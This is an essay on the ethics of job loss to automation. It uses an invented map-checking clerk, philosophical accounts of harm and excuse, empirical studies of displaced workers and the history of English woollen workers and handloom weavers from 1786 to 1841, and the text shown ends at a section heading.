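# Losing a job to automation as a moral harm: what workers knew, and who is responsible

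## The question and its terms

Automation means giving machines or software work that people used to do. English woollen workers protested against it in the 1780s, and employers now cite it when they dismiss office staff. Economists mostly study how automation affects employment and wages across a whole country. The moral question is whether anybody has treated an individual worker badly when that worker loses a job to automation. This is harder to answer because nearly everyone knows that technology destroys some jobs, and someone who knowingly takes a risk sometimes has little ground to complain about the result.

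In an invented case, a clerk has worked for fifteen years at a company that makes digital maps. She checks road names, junctions and speed limits against survey photographs and corrects the mistakes. Over those years she reads news about automation, first warehouse robots, then self-driving lorries, then chatbots, and she talks about it at lunch. Nobody at the company ever suggests that map checking will be automated next. One morning her manager calls all forty checkers into a room, tells them that the company has bought software that does their work, and asks them to hand in their passes by noon.

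That morning raises four questions:

1. Did losing the job harm her?
2. Did anyone wrong her?
3. Does her general knowledge that technology changes work excuse anyone?
4. Who is answerable, and for what?

People who argue about automation often answer one of these questions and treat the rest as settled. But someone can think that the dismissal harmed the clerk badly and that nobody did anything wrong, or that the company treated her shabbily even if she finds a better job within the week.

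### Harm and wrong

The American legal philosopher Joel Feinberg tied harm to interests. In *Harm and Self-Interest*, he wrote that a person has an interest in something when she has a stake in it, so that she gains or loses depending on how it turns out. Some of these are welfare interests, in things a person needs whatever else she wants from life, such as health and enough money. Others are ulterior interests, in long-range goals like raising a family or building a house. A salary serves both kinds. Disappointment alone is not a harm on this account. A football fan with no bet on the match may long for a win but has no stake in the result. So if the clerk's dismissal is a harm, it is because of her stake in the job, not her distress. The records of Dutch workers at firms that automated give some idea of how large such a stake can be.

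Feinberg added that in the usual legal sense only people can harm, because only people can invade an interest, though in the ordinary sense an earthquake or a plague does enormous harm. The ordinary sense is the useful one here, so harm means a setback to someone's interests, whether or not anyone is at fault.

A wrong is a breach of what one person owes another, and it gives the other person grounds for complaint. Many harms involve no such breach. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill gave the example of someone who succeeds in an overcrowded profession or a competitive examination. The winner profits from the losers' wasted effort, but the losers have no legal or moral right to protection from that kind of suffering. Mill thought society steps in only when the winner has used fraud, treachery or force.

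On one view, this fits the clerk very well, because she offered one way of checking maps and lost to somebody who offered a cheaper one. On another view, she never entered a contest. She had a fifteen-year relationship with the company that made the decision, and people in long relationships tend to owe each other more than rival candidates do. Even Mill's own exceptions might apply to her. If her manager signed the software contract in February and told her in March that her job was safe, "treachery" is not too strong a word. Mill also remarked that such clashes of interest often arise from bad social institutions and are unavoidable while those institutions last. A worker could therefore complain about the rules even if nobody had broken them.

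Wrongs without harm are rarer, but examples are easy to construct. Suppose the manager reads the clerk's private letters, reseals them and never uses what he learned. He has wronged her, even though she loses nothing and never finds out.

### Justification and excuse

A person who admits to having done something harmful can defend it in more than one way. In *Justification, Excuse, and Mitigation in Criminal Law*, the legal philosopher John Gardner began with the accusation "Why did you hit him?" Someone who answers that the other man was strangling him and he had to protect himself is attempting to justify the blow, because he presents it as the right thing to do in the circumstances. Someone who answers that the man had been winding him up all afternoon and he lost his temper is offering an excuse, because he presents the blow as an understandable mistake. Someone who says that a new medicine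 left him with no idea what he was doing is, for Gardner, not excusing himself but denying responsibility altogether. Austin (1961), in *A Plea for Excuses*, used a simpler division, in which a justification denies that the act was wrong and an excuse denies that the agent was responsible for it.

The difference between Gardner and Austin matters when managers explain job cuts. A manager who says "the market left us no choice" could be admitting that the company did wrong and asking for understanding, because it was under heavy pressure and most companies would have done the same. The manager could also mean that the market made the cuts and the company didn't really do anything, which would admit no wrong.

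Here, a justification is a reason that makes an act permissible despite the harm it does, and an excuse is a reason that removes or lessens blame for an act that was still wrong. An act can have one without the other. Suppose the clerks kept missing one-way streets, which delayed ambulances, and the software catches nearly all of these errors. The company has a justification for using it and needs no excuse. Suppose instead that the software firm forged its test results and the program turns out to be worse than the clerks. The company was wrong to dismiss forty people, but the forgery gives it a decent excuse. A manager who wanted to get rid of the clerk over an old quarrel, and used the software as a pretext, has neither a justification nor an excuse.

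A justified act can still leave someone with a complaint. *Enforcement Rights Against Non-Culpable Non-Just Intrusion*, a paper on the ethics of defensive force, gives the example of shooting an innocent bystander in the leg to save a million lives. This still infringes her right not to be shot, whereas shooting a would-be murderer in the leg, when nothing else will stop him, does not wrong him. The bystander can agree that the shot was right and still expect someone to pay for her hospital treatment. Two people could likewise agree that the map company was right to buy the software and disagree about whether the company owes the clerk anything.

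The clerk's knowledge is hard to place in this scheme because excuses normally concern the state of the person who acted, such as provocation or duress, and the clerk is the person who suffered. Her knowledge might matter in one of three ways. By staying in the job despite what she knew, she might have accepted the risk. That would resemble consent, which Gardner lists among the justifications in criminal law, and it would mean that nobody wronged her. Or the company might say that it reasonably believed she was prepared, which would be an excuse in the proper sense. Or her knowledge might make her partly responsible for her position, because she could have retrained and didn't. These claims need different evidence, and they come in degrees because, as Gardner observes, guilt outside a courtroom is not all-or-nothing.

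### Displacement and technological unemployment

Displacement is the loss of a particular worker's job because a machine or program takes over the work. It can happen while total employment is rising. Technological unemployment is a condition of a whole economy. Its classic definition comes from the economist John Maynard Keynes (1930), who described it in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* as unemployment that arises because people discover ways of saving labour faster than they find new uses for it. He thought it "only a temporary phase of maladjustment" and predicted that living standards in progressive countries would be four to eight times higher in a hundred years.

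Keynes could be right about that and the clerk would still be out of work. If the map company dismisses its forty checkers and the software firm hires sixty engineers, employment rises by twenty, but forty people have lost their jobs. Unless the checkers are among the sixty, the new jobs have gone to other people. Labour-saving technology can also cause unemployment without any dismissals if employers stop hiring.

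In the nineteenth century, Mill discussed the copyists whom the printing press put out of work, and whom compositors and pressmen soon outnumbered. In *The Principles of Political Economy*, he did not think that machinery often hurt the working classes as a whole, even temporarily, because employers usually introduced it slowly and paid for it out of new savings. He argued that an improvement raises the return on capital, which gives owners higher profits or customers lower prices. People save and invest part of this gain, and the new investment eventually supports more production and more work. The copyist may not benefit from any of this. Mill considered the long-run benefit conclusive against the objections to machinery. But improvements almost always put some class of workers out of work, and he described these workers as "sacrificed to the gains of their fellow-citizens and of posterity."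 He said that governments were therefore still obliged to relieve, and if possible prevent, the damage to people living through the change.

New jobs elsewhere matter somewhat to workers who lose theirs, although Arnet (2023), in *"Technological Unemployment" and the Writers' Strike*, calls the question of whether such jobs are appearing "rather beside the point" for them. A growing job market makes it more likely that the clerk will find other work, which reduces the harm, and a general gain in prosperity may be part of the company's justification. But the company cannot answer her complaint, if she has one, by pointing to the total number of jobs, because her complaint is about how particular people treated her. Similarly, a council that pulls down a man's house to build a road does not answer his complaint by showing that the town has more houses than it had last year.

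### Generic awareness and specific warning

Generic awareness is knowing that technology destroys some jobs, without knowing which, where or when. A worker has a specific warning if she learns those details early enough to act on them. The clerk had plenty of generic awareness but no specific warning, because the details she heard on Tuesday left her only until noon, which was too little time to act.

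Generic awareness is now widespread in the United States. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that 71% of American adults expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next twenty years, up from 64% in 2024. The Philadelphia Fed's *It's You, Not Me* (2026) surveyed 2,632 employed adults around the turn of the year. Nearly 63% agreed that AI was affecting the job market overall, but only 27% agreed that it was affecting their own job and career opportunities, and 47% disagreed. Both statements were about the present, so a worker could disagree that AI was affecting their own job and still worry about next year.

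Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026), in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, asked American workers how likely they were to lose their job to generative AI within two years. The average answer was 20%. Among workers who did not use generative AI at work, 53% put the chance below 5%, while one in ten users put it above 50%. Fear rose with hours of use, which suggests that people learn something from watching the software do their work. But the researchers found no statistically significant effect on layoffs or job postings in the more exposed occupations, so fear has so far been a poor guide to who would lose their job.

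Whether a one-in-five chance of dismissal gives a worker enough reason to retrain depends on what retraining would cost and how much it would save her. Suppose that it would cost the clerk £10,000 and save her £40,000 if she were dismissed. At 20%, the expected saving is 0.2 × £40,000, or £8,000, so retraining isn't worth the cost. If the company told her that the department would close in eighteen months, the expected saving would be close to £40,000 and she would enrol. If retraining cost only £5,000, the 20% chance would be reason enough.

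Mill's example of a man about to cross an unsafe bridge is useful here, though Mill used it to discuss when the state may interfere with people for their own good. If the danger is a risk and not a certainty, Mill thought, others should warn the man and let him decide. The warning has to be about this bridge. A man who has read that some bridges in the county are rotten perhaps ought to be careful, but he doesn't know whether this one is rotten. Much real information falls between these two cases, as when a chief executive tells shareholders that half the company's office work will disappear within three years. The difficulty is how much a worker must know before an employer can rely on that knowledge. American telephone operators faced this difficulty between 1920 and 1940, when they knew that change was coming but not when.

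### Who might be answerable

At least six parties had some part in the clerk's Tuesday:

- the developer, who built the software
- the deployer, here the map company, which used it in place of its workers
- the investors, who financed one firm or the other and take the profits
- the customers, who get cheaper maps
- the government, which writes employment law and pays for unemployment benefits and retraining, or doesn't
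- the worker, who might have prepared

Being responsible can mean several things. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) asked 272 experts who was responsible for addressing 24 kinds of AI risk, including inequality and unemployment. It split responsibility into obligation (who should take the lead), capability (who has the skills and resources) and causal influence (who contributes to the harm). Across most of the risks, the experts gave the highest ratings to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. They gave members of the public, including employees, moderate responsibility at most. One panellist, commenting on fraud, objected that rating governments in this way was a category error, since a judge is not responsible for crimes in the way a criminal is. The objection seems fair, because having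 a duty to deal with a harm is different from being to blame for it, and a single score combines the two.

In the clerk's case, different kinds of responsibility fall on different parties. The developer made the dismissal possible but may never have heard of her. *A Roboticist's Guide to the Engineering Ethics of Job Automation* (2023) begins by noting that automation engineers have had little help in working out their responsibility for jobs that become obsolete. The map company chose to dismiss her and set the date. The government did neither, but may still have the strongest duty to help. Arnet reaches that last conclusion by treating technological unemployment as bad luck that calls for something like disaster relief. The only alternative, he argues, is to expect workers to predict every major technological change. But job loss can also be treated as the result of a decision, since someone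 at the map company signed a contract. That decision may or may not make the company blameworthy, and one party's duty to help need not cancel another's.

Nine cases between 1786 and 2026 help separate the elements that are mixed together in the clerk's story, because a different one stands out in each case. The case of Dutch workers at automating firms concerns how much a displaced worker loses, and that of English woollen workers concerns what happens when the law itself has created expectations. American telephone operators raise the question of whether it is enough for workers to know that automation is coming if they don't know when. The case of the mathematician Norbert Wiener concerns what an engineer can refuse to do, and that of West Coast dockworkers concerns whether payment settles the complaint. Layoff notice laws raise the question of what a warning has to contain, and Chinese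 dismissal cases raise the question of whether automation is the employer's own choice. The last two cases concern whether young workers can have a complaint about jobs that nobody offered them, and whether it matters that someone else would have built the start-up Mechanize's technology anyway.

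## Dutch workers at firms that automated: what is lost and whether it is a harm

Whether dismissal set back the clerk's interests depends on how she would have fared if the map company had not bought the software. Nobody can observe that for one person, but researchers can estimate it for a large group by comparing them with similar people whose employers did not automate at the time. *What Happens to Workers at Firms that Automate?* (Bessen, Goos and colleagues, 2020) does this with Dutch tax and benefit records for 2000 to 2016, linked to an annual survey in which firms report how much they pay outside specialists for automation. The survey does not identify the technology, but companies told the researchers that the spending covers things like self-service checkouts, warehouse systems and automated customer service. The data cover 35,567 firms, which employed about five million people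 a year.

The average firm spent 0.44% of its other costs on automation, but the spending tended to come in bursts. The researchers counted a year as an automation event if the firm's automation spending, as a share of its costs, was at least three times its average in other years. About 29% of firms had at least one such year. Firms that automate also tend to grow faster, so comparing them with all other firms would have been misleading. Instead, the researchers compared workers at a firm that automated in 2005, say, with workers at firms that automated in 2010 or later. They matched workers by sector, year and previous earnings, and focused on those with at least three years at the firm.

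These long-serving workers became more likely to leave after their firm automated. In the fifth year, 12.5% of those still there left, against 8.8% in the comparison group. Over the five years, they spent about 13 more days out of work than the comparison group, which averaged 82. They earned 1% less than the comparison group in the first year and 3% less in the fifth. In total, they lost about 10% of one year's pay, or €4,000. In the version published in 2025, Bessen and colleagues put the loss at 9%. Unemployment and other benefits replaced only about 15% of the lost earnings. A few more workers also retired early.

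The average loss of €4,000 over five years includes people who kept their jobs, so some workers may have lost much more. If one worker in ten lost a job because of the automation and these workers bore the whole loss, each would have lost about €40,000, or a full year's pay. The true distribution is unknown because the records do not show whose tasks were automated or whether workers who left had quit.

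Losses were larger for older workers and at smaller firms. The 2020 version also found larger losses among workers poorly paid for their age, and the published version found them among workers with mid-level education. People hired within the previous three years lost nothing on average. They may have had fewer skills useful only to that employer, or the firm may have hired them with the new system in mind. When firms made similarly large purchases of computers, their long-serving workers did not lose earnings, so the losses do not seem to follow from new technology in general.

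Some people at these firms gained. *Robots and Workers* (Acemoglu, Koster and Ozgen, 2025) followed 333,000 Dutch industrial workers from 2009 to 2020. At firms that adopted robots, wages were about 5.4% lower for workers whose tasks robots could take over and 3.4% higher for the rest. Part of this gap arose because robot-using firms already employed people with higher earning potential in the jobs that robots could not do. When the study tracked the same individuals over time, the effects shrank to a 1% loss and a 1.5% gain.

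### What mass layoffs add

The best-known evidence on the cost of losing a job comes from Pennsylvania in the early 1980s. In *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers*, Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (1992) used the state's quarterly earnings records for 1974 to 1986. They studied people who had worked for the same firm for at least six years and left during a mass layoff, defined as a fall in the firm's employment to more than 30% below its late-1970s peak. They compared them with workers who stayed with their employers until at least 1986.

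Six years after leaving, the displaced workers still earned $1,500 less per quarter than expected, a loss of 25%. Their earnings had begun to fall about three years before they left and showed little recovery after the third year. Manufacturing workers who moved to another sector lost 38%, but even those who found jobs in their old industry lost 20%. A weak local economy explained only part of this. The average loss would have been an estimated 30% or so smaller if all of Pennsylvania had been doing as well as Philadelphia.

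Sullivan and von Wachter (2009), in *Job Displacement and Mortality*, matched the Pennsylvania records to death records up to 2006. Among men who had held their jobs for years, the death rate in the year after displacement was 50% to 100% higher than expected. Twenty years later it was still 10% to 15% higher. If the increase lasted for life, a man displaced at 40 would lose between 1 and 1.5 years of life expectancy. There was little effect for men close to retirement. Death is rare in middle age, so the absolute risk can be small even after it doubles, for example from two men in a thousand per year to four. Mortality rose more among workers who lost more earnings, which suggests that money was part of the reason, though Sullivan and von Wachter also point to stress.

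These studies show how badly losing a long-held job can go, but they are a poor guide to what workers usually lose when a firm automates. The Pennsylvania workers left failing firms during a severe recession, when many others nearby were also looking for work, whereas a firm that automates may be thriving. In *Automatic Reaction*, an earlier version of the Dutch study, Bessen and colleagues noted that automation displaces far fewer workers than mass layoffs do, and more gradually. They also found little change in daily wages after automation, whereas Dutch workers who go through mass layoffs tend to end up in worse-paid jobs. The mortality figures may not apply in the Netherlands either. Sullivan and von Wachter noted that European studies had found mixed results, with extra deaths among displaced workers in Sweden but none in Finland, and that Europeans often have universal health insurance.

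Some evidence also suggests that losing a job to technology is worse than losing it for other reasons. Fortune (2026) reported on a study by two Goldman Sachs economists, Pierfrancesco Mei and Jessica Rindels. They used four decades of data on individual Americans to follow workers in occupations they identified as taken over by technology since 1980. According to the television station KTVZ, workers displaced from these occupations could take a month longer to find a new job, and their real earnings fell by more than 3%, while the effect on other workers was negligible.

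The two studies measure different situations, which may explain why this result seems to conflict with the Dutch one. In the Dutch study, one firm automates while similar firms wait for at least five years, so a worker who leaves can use the same skills at one of those firms. The Goldman Sachs economists looked at occupations that were declining everywhere. The clerk's prospects therefore depend a good deal on whether other map companies are buying the same software.

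The newest comparable study, *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026), found yet another pattern among 5,414 multinational firms that could buy GitHub Copilot, an AI assistant for programmers. Firms tended to buy it when an existing software contract came up for review, and they had set the review dates before Copilot existed. A comparison of firms with early and late reviews is therefore unlikely to be distorted by early buyers growing faster. Within a year, adoption cut hiring of technical staff by 29%, from about 55 people a quarter to 39, but did not increase the number of people leaving. The losses fell on applicants, mostly for junior coding jobs, rather than on existing employees.

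The data end in June 2025, before enterprise versions of the rival coding tools Claude Code and Cursor went on sale. Copilot at that time mostly suggested code and answered questions, so we can learn little from the result about software that can do a whole job. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, a Danish study of AI chatbots, ruled out effects on earnings or hours larger than 2% after two years, but it has the same limitation.

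### Whether the loss is a harm

On the simplest account, which is comparative, an event harms someone if it leaves her worse off than she would otherwise have been. The Dutch study fits this account closely because its comparison group stands in for what would otherwise have happened. The workers lost on average, so automation harmed at least some of them, though not necessarily all. If the clerk finds a better-paid job within the week and would never have looked for it otherwise, the dismissal may have done her no lasting harm, even if it was unpleasant.

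The account depends on what "otherwise" means, which is unclear. Suppose the map company keeps its forty checkers, a rival buys the software, and the map company goes bankrupt a year later. Compared with that future, the clerk lost one year's work by being dismissed, but she may have lost the rest of her career compared with a future in which nobody invents the software. The choice of comparison also affects real estimates. Jacobson and colleagues found that displaced workers were losing $1,500 a quarter after five years when compared with Pennsylvania workers generally, but $1,200 when compared with people who kept their jobs at the same shrinking firms, because those people had also suffered from the firms' decline. The Dutch study compares workers at firms that automate now with workers at firms that automate at least five years later, so the loss it estimates is probably smaller than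 the loss compared with a world where the firm never automates.

The comparative account also counts too many things as harms. If the company considers giving the clerk a £1,000 bonus and decides against it, she is £1,000 worse off than she would have been with it, but few people would say that the company harmed her. She had no claim to the bonus, but people disagree about whether she had any claim to the job.

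In *Harm to Others* (1984), Feinberg asked which harms the criminal law may prevent, and for that purpose he counted only setbacks to interests that are also wrongs. On this narrower definition, the Dutch figures cannot show that anybody suffered a harm, because earnings records don't show whether an employer broke a duty. The definition suits a legislator deciding what to ban. It is less useful for thinking about automation, because many people believe of a displaced worker that "the loss harmed her, but nobody wronged her", and the definition makes that a contradiction. On the wider definition, the Dutch workers who lost a year's pay suffered a harm, and whether anyone wronged them remains open.

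### Skill, standing and meaning

Earnings are only part of what a worker has at stake in a job. The clerk may be the person colleagues ask about a strange junction in Leeds, and she may care that ambulance drivers rely on her corrections. She has put fifteen years into becoming good at this work, and being good at something that matters is a common long-range goal. This gives her a stake in the job that Feinberg's football fan, who merely longs for a win, does not have in the game.

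In *Replaceable but Employed*, the economist Joshua Gans (2026) argues that an invention can take some of this away without replacing anybody. Besides pay, workers in his model value producing something useful and the difference that their own performance makes. Once a machine exists that could do the clerk's job, the maps are as useful as before, but her contribution makes less difference because the company could manage without her. This can happen even if the company never uses the machine.

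The model also implies that this loss can lead to displacement. Suppose people will check maps for £30,000 a year while their work makes a real difference, and a machine would cost £31,000. The company keeps its human checkers. The developer then demonstrates the machine in public, checking maps feels less worthwhile, and people want £32,000 to do it. The machine is now cheaper than the workers, although it has not improved. A worker on a fixed contract may bear the loss herself instead. If she earns £33,000 and would have worked for £30,000, she will stay even after the job becomes worth £2,000 less to her. Gans adds that a developer may profit by demonstrating a machine publicly before licensing it, so invention can be profitable even when it makes people worse off overall.

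Gans models this loss but does not measure it, and nobody knows how large it is for real workers. The loss can also happen without machines. If the company hires a second expert on road junctions, the clerk's own performance matters less, and she has little ground for complaint. A machine differs mostly in scale, because one invention can make every map checker in the country less necessary at once.

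Loi (2015), in *Technological unemployment and human disenhancement*, defines disenhancement as the worsening of people's abilities and expectations through technology, the opposite of hoped-for enhancements such as memory drugs or better eyesight. Loi argues that even a technology that creates demand for more sophisticated skills than those it replaces can disenhance people overall if automation is removing many middle-class jobs, as some widely accepted economic theories hold. Loi concludes that current innovations in information technology are morally objectionable because they disenhance more people than they enhance.

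The conclusion depends on a count that is hard to carry out. Among the Dutch industrial workers, robots lowered wages for some and raised them for others, and the large computer purchases did not reduce long-serving workers' earnings. It is also somewhat unclear what gets worse. At noon on Tuesday the clerk can spot a wrong speed limit as well as she could at nine, but she has lost the chance to earn a living by it. The skill will fade only later, if she has no reason to practise. Still, Loi has identified something that a comparison of salaries would miss. If the clerk finds equally well-paid work that needs none of what she learned, her income recovers but her skill still goes to waste.

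Scripter (2026, *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?*) describes a common reply, that people can find the goods of work elsewhere, often in better activities. This may well be true of a Dutch worker who retires early on a good pension and restores boats, but it is less convincing for a 45-year-old who spends her days applying for jobs, since most of the better activities require money or peace of mind.

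### Competition and losses through prices

So the clerk can suffer a serious harm, and not only to her income. Mill's argument about competition was meant for people in her position, or at least for people who look very like them. In chapter 5 of *On Liberty*, he says that society may interfere with conduct only when it damages other people's interests, but that such damage does not always justify interference. People who pursue legitimate aims often cause loss to others, and Mill thought it better for humanity as a whole that this should not deter them. For Mill, this is why a candidate who fails an examination has no claim against one who passes.

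Mill's argument rests on the results of a general practice, not on the winner's rights. He makes this clear in the next paragraph, where he says society has authority over trade in principle because selling goods affects other people. He supports free trade because it produces cheap and good products, and he says the principle of individual liberty is not really at stake. He takes the same view of rules that make employers protect workers in dangerous jobs. So Mill is not saying that a company may dismiss people however it likes. His argument about competition is compatible with a rule about dismissals that does more good than harm.

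Economists draw a similar line between losses caused by price changes and losses that people impose directly. Suppose a baker who sells 100 loaves a day at £3 has to cut the price to £2 when a second bakery opens. The baker loses £100 a day, but the customers save the same amount, so there is no overall loss. Now suppose a factory saves £20 a day by not filtering its smoke, and the soot costs a nearby laundry £100 in extra washing. Nobody receives that £100, and together the two businesses are £80 worse off. Economists see a reason to tax or restrict the soot, but they generally see no such reason to protect the baker.

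Much of the clerk's loss is like the baker's, because the salary the map company no longer pays her goes to its owners, its customers and the software firm. But most of the Dutch workers' loss came from days out of work rather than lower daily pay. Nobody receives the work they would have done on those days, or the years of life that displaced men in Pennsylvania lost. These losses are more like the soot. Gans likewise treats lost meaning at firms that never adopt the machine as a loss that falls outside the market. The argument that price losses involve no waste also works best when people can insure themselves, and no insurer would have sold the clerk a policy against map-checking software. Even where the argument works, it shows only that the losses are no greater than the gains, not that the right people bore them.

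It is also unclear who the clerk's competitor is. Since software does not apply for jobs, her rival is the software firm, which offers the map company another way to get its maps checked. Mill's argument is a good defence of that firm. The contest is not unfair just because no human can match a program that runs all night for almost nothing. An examination candidate who sits next to a genius has no chance either, and has no complaint for that reason. A better objection is that the clerk did not know there was a contest. The company may have considered the rival offer for months, but it never asked her whether she would learn to supervise the software or accept different work.

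### What an employer owes

That objection is against the map company, which was the clerk's customer, in the sense that it bought her labour, and not her competitor. The company might say that it acted like a shopper who switches to a cheaper bakery and owes the old baker no explanation. The comparison would be fair enough if the clerk had been a freelancer who checked maps for six publishers.

But she was an employee, and for fifteen years the company decided what she worked on and learned. Much of her knowledge was of its own maps and procedures, which made her more valuable there than anywhere else, whereas the baker can sell the next loaf to anyone. The Pennsylvania workers who found jobs in their old industry still lost a fifth of their earnings, which suggests that this extra value to one employer can be a large part of what a worker loses. Jacobson and colleagues concluded that the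 losses came largely from something in the employment relationship itself, though they could not identify it.

The company can reply that it paid her for those years, and that she could have left at any time for a better job, owing only the usual notice. If she may leave to earn more, it is hard to see why the company may not replace her to save money. This is a fair objection to a duty to keep her forever. It is a weaker objection to a duty to help her through the change, because a company with forty checkers can usually cope when one leaves, whereas the clerk has only one job. At a firm with three employees, an employee's departure would do more damage, so the firm's duty to help her might be smaller.

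Catholic Bridge's *Is it morally wrong to increase efficiency at the cost of jobs?*, a reply to an engineer worried about eliminating jobs, argues that employers should reassign displaced workers, retrain them or help them find other jobs, but only as far as their obligations to other employees, customers, suppliers and investors allow. Where workers need more help than that, it says public authorities have considerable responsibility.

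The answer also treats the harm as a side effect of cutting payroll, but this is true only of the months the clerk may spend looking for work. Although managers are unlikely to intend that anyone stays unemployed, they do intend to end her employment, because the company saves money by no longer paying her.

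## English woollen workers and handloom weavers, 1786 to 1841: expectations the law had created

The map company never promised the clerk a job for life, but many English woollen workers thought the law protected them better than an employer's promise could. In the sixteenth century, Parliament had passed laws restricting who could weave cloth and which machines could finish it, and those laws were still in force in 1800. Between 1803 and 1814 Parliament suspended and then repealed them. Someone who has planned a working life around a law may have a complaint when the state removes it, even if a baker who loses customers to a cheaper rival has none.

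### The petition of 1786 and the merchants' declaration of 1791

The earliest protest in this case, a petition printed in the Leeds newspapers in June 1786, did not mention the old laws. It came from men around Leeds who scribbled wool by hand, preparing the fibres for spinning. Modern History Sourcebook's *Leeds Woollen Workers Petition, 1786* gives the text. The petitioners wrote that a scribbling machine did as much in twelve hours as ten men and ran day and night, so it did the daily work of twenty. Eight men tended it, four on each shift, so each machine put twelve men out of work. They counted 170 machines to the south-west of Leeds, which had therefore displaced 2,040 men, and supposed that there were nearly as many machines in the other directions, bringing the total to "full four thousand" men. They reached eight thousand by adding one boy from each family who could no longer learn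 the trade.

The estimate assumes that the amount of wool stayed the same. By the petitioners' figures, output would have had to grow to two and a half times its old level before machine work employed as many scribblers as hand work had.

Anthologies pair the petition with a declaration by the Cloth Merchants of Leeds, *Support for Machinery by Yorkshire Cloth Merchants, 1791*, although it came five years later and concerned machines for dressing finished cloth. The sixty-one firms that signed it argued that other parts of Yorkshire already had these machines, that other counties had ordered them, that foreign competitors paid half as much for labour, and that Leeds would lose its trade without the machines. They wrote that the scribbling mill, the spinning frame and the flying shuttle had each alarmed the workers at first but had raised wages and increased trade.

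Trade did grow. The House of Commons' *Report from the Committee on the state of the woollen manufacture* (1806) shows Yorkshire's output of broad cloth rising from 190,332 pieces in 1792 to 300,237 in 1805, an increase of 58%. This is well short of two and a half times, but the growth also made work for spinners and weavers. The committee added that small clothiers could now hire expensive machines by the job at public mills, so the machines that displaced the scribblers helped other people in the same villages set up on their own.

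The petitioners had already heard the advice to learn another trade. They asked who would feed their families in the meantime, and what would happen if another machine took over the new trade, leaving them to starve through "our third apprenticeship". Their fear was reasonable. A scribbler who began a seven-year apprenticeship as a cloth dresser that summer would still have had nearly two years to serve in October 1791, when the merchants met to buy machines for dressing cloth.

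The merchants promised that, if the new machines caused a temporary shortage of work, they would give preference to workmen already settled in the parish "who give no Opposition to the present Scheme". So they accepted that workers harmed by the machines deserved something in return, but a worker who signed a petition against the machines would forfeit it.

### Parliament withdraws the old laws

Other woollen workers did rely on the law. An Act of 1551 banned gig mills, which raised the nap on cloth. Another, from 1555, limited the number of looms anyone could keep in one building. The Statute of Artificers of 1563 required seven years' apprenticeship in many trades, including weaving. In 1803 Parliament suspended the woollen laws for a year, then kept renewing the suspension.

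In February 1806 Gloucestershire weavers petitioned the Commons. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, they accused the master clothiers of making fortunes at the expense of employment that Parliament had "held out and guaranteed" to them as a reward for long and faithful service. They also said they had not opposed the suspension in 1803 because they understood that the masters had pledged to bring in a general revision of the laws early in the next session, which the masters never did.

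The committee that reported later that year was sympathetic but gave them nothing. It told the clothiers who wove at home that their fear of being driven out by factories was, for the time being, "wholly without foundation", since the Leeds, Halifax and Huddersfield factories made no more than 8,000 pieces a year. It added that even if the fear were well founded, Parliament should not necessarily interfere, because every Briton had a birthright to use his capital as he liked, provided he did not infringe other people's rights or property. The weavers argued that completing an apprenticeship had given them a right that owners of capital should not infringe.

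Parliament repealed the woollen laws in the *Woollen Manufacture Act 1809*, and in 1814 it debated the apprenticeship rule for other trades. George Rose, who had brought in the bill for wool, had since chaired a committee on the petitions and come to think that the workers had a very strong case. According to Hansard, he told the House he was not surprised that men who had paid to learn a trade, knowing that the law reserved it for them, tried to enforce the law. Serjeant Onslow, who proposed the repeal, said that most manufacturing workers had never served a legal apprenticeship and that he wanted to protect them. He also argued that the rule trapped people in dying trades, and that when the buckle trade failed, many thousands would have starved or gone on parish relief if anyone had enforced it. Another member counted 300,000 signatures for keeping the law and 2,000 against it. Parliament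 repealed the apprenticeship rule that year.

Employers had long been ignoring the apprenticeship rule. William Cunningham's *The Industrial Revolution* quotes John Lees, a Halifax merchant and manufacturer, who testified in 1803 that not one woollen worker in ten had served a regular apprenticeship. Lees thought a youth could learn weaving in twelve months, and that enforcing the statute would put nine-tenths of the workers out of a job. He had an interest in saying so, but the Leeds cloth halls had also accepted five years' apprenticeship instead of seven.

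### The Luddites and the handloom weavers

The Luddites, who broke machines, came a generation after the petitioners of 1786, though writers on automation sometimes call the petitioners Luddites too. The Luddites first appeared in 1811 among the stocking knitters of Nottinghamshire and took their name from a leader, Ned Ludd, who probably never existed. The National Archives' *Why did the Luddites protest?* includes a poster offering a reward for the men who destroyed three knitting machines in January 1812. Knitting frames were already two centuries old, and the knitters mostly objected to employers who used them to make shoddy stockings, cut rates or hired people without an apprenticeship. The movement spread in 1812 to Lancashire, where crowds attacked power looms, and to the croppers of Yorkshire, who sheared the surface of finished cloth. Parliament made frame-breaking a capital crime,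 and the attacks had mostly ended by 1816.

The croppers had less legal protection than the weavers. As Cunningham explains, nobody was sure whether the gig mills of 1802 were the machines Parliament had banned in 1551, and the shearing frames that could replace croppers were too new for any statute to cover. The 1806 committee concluded that machine-finished cloth was at least as good as hand-finished and declined to enforce the ban.

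The handloom weavers were a far larger group, and most of them wove cotton. History of Information, a reference website, puts their number in the United Kingdom at 400,000 during the boom of 1795 to 1805. One of them told a parliamentary committee that he had earned 26 or 27 shillings a week in 1797, according to Hansard's *Hand Loom Weavers*. By the early 1830s many cotton weavers earned six or seven shillings a week. Power looms were only part of the reason, since earnings had already fallen a long way before the machines were common. Britain had about 2,400 power looms in 1813 and about 100,000 twenty years later. Plain weaving was easy to learn, so discharged soldiers, Irish migrants and weavers' own children kept entering the trade and bidding down pay.

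In 1811 cotton weavers from Manchester, Bolton and the west of Scotland asked Parliament for help during a slump in sales. The committee replied that the objections to labour-saving machines would have applied equally to the loom itself, and warned that a grant to one distressed group would excite "expectations unbounded in extent" (Hansard, *On Petition of Several Weavers, &c*). By 1827 the Select Committee on Emigration was describing the move from handloom to power loom as gradual but certain (*The Plight of the Handloom Weavers*). In December 1837 a member of Parliament proposed laws to raise the weavers' wages or cut their taxes, but the government had already appointed a commission. Its report, which the economist Nassau Senior completed in 1841, rejected any attempt to fix wages by law.

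Cunningham thought the government was right to do little, because handloom weaving was "already doomed". This is a good reason not to prop up the trade, but it has little bearing on what anyone owed the weavers. They may still have been owed help even if their trade could not be saved.

### What the economists conceded

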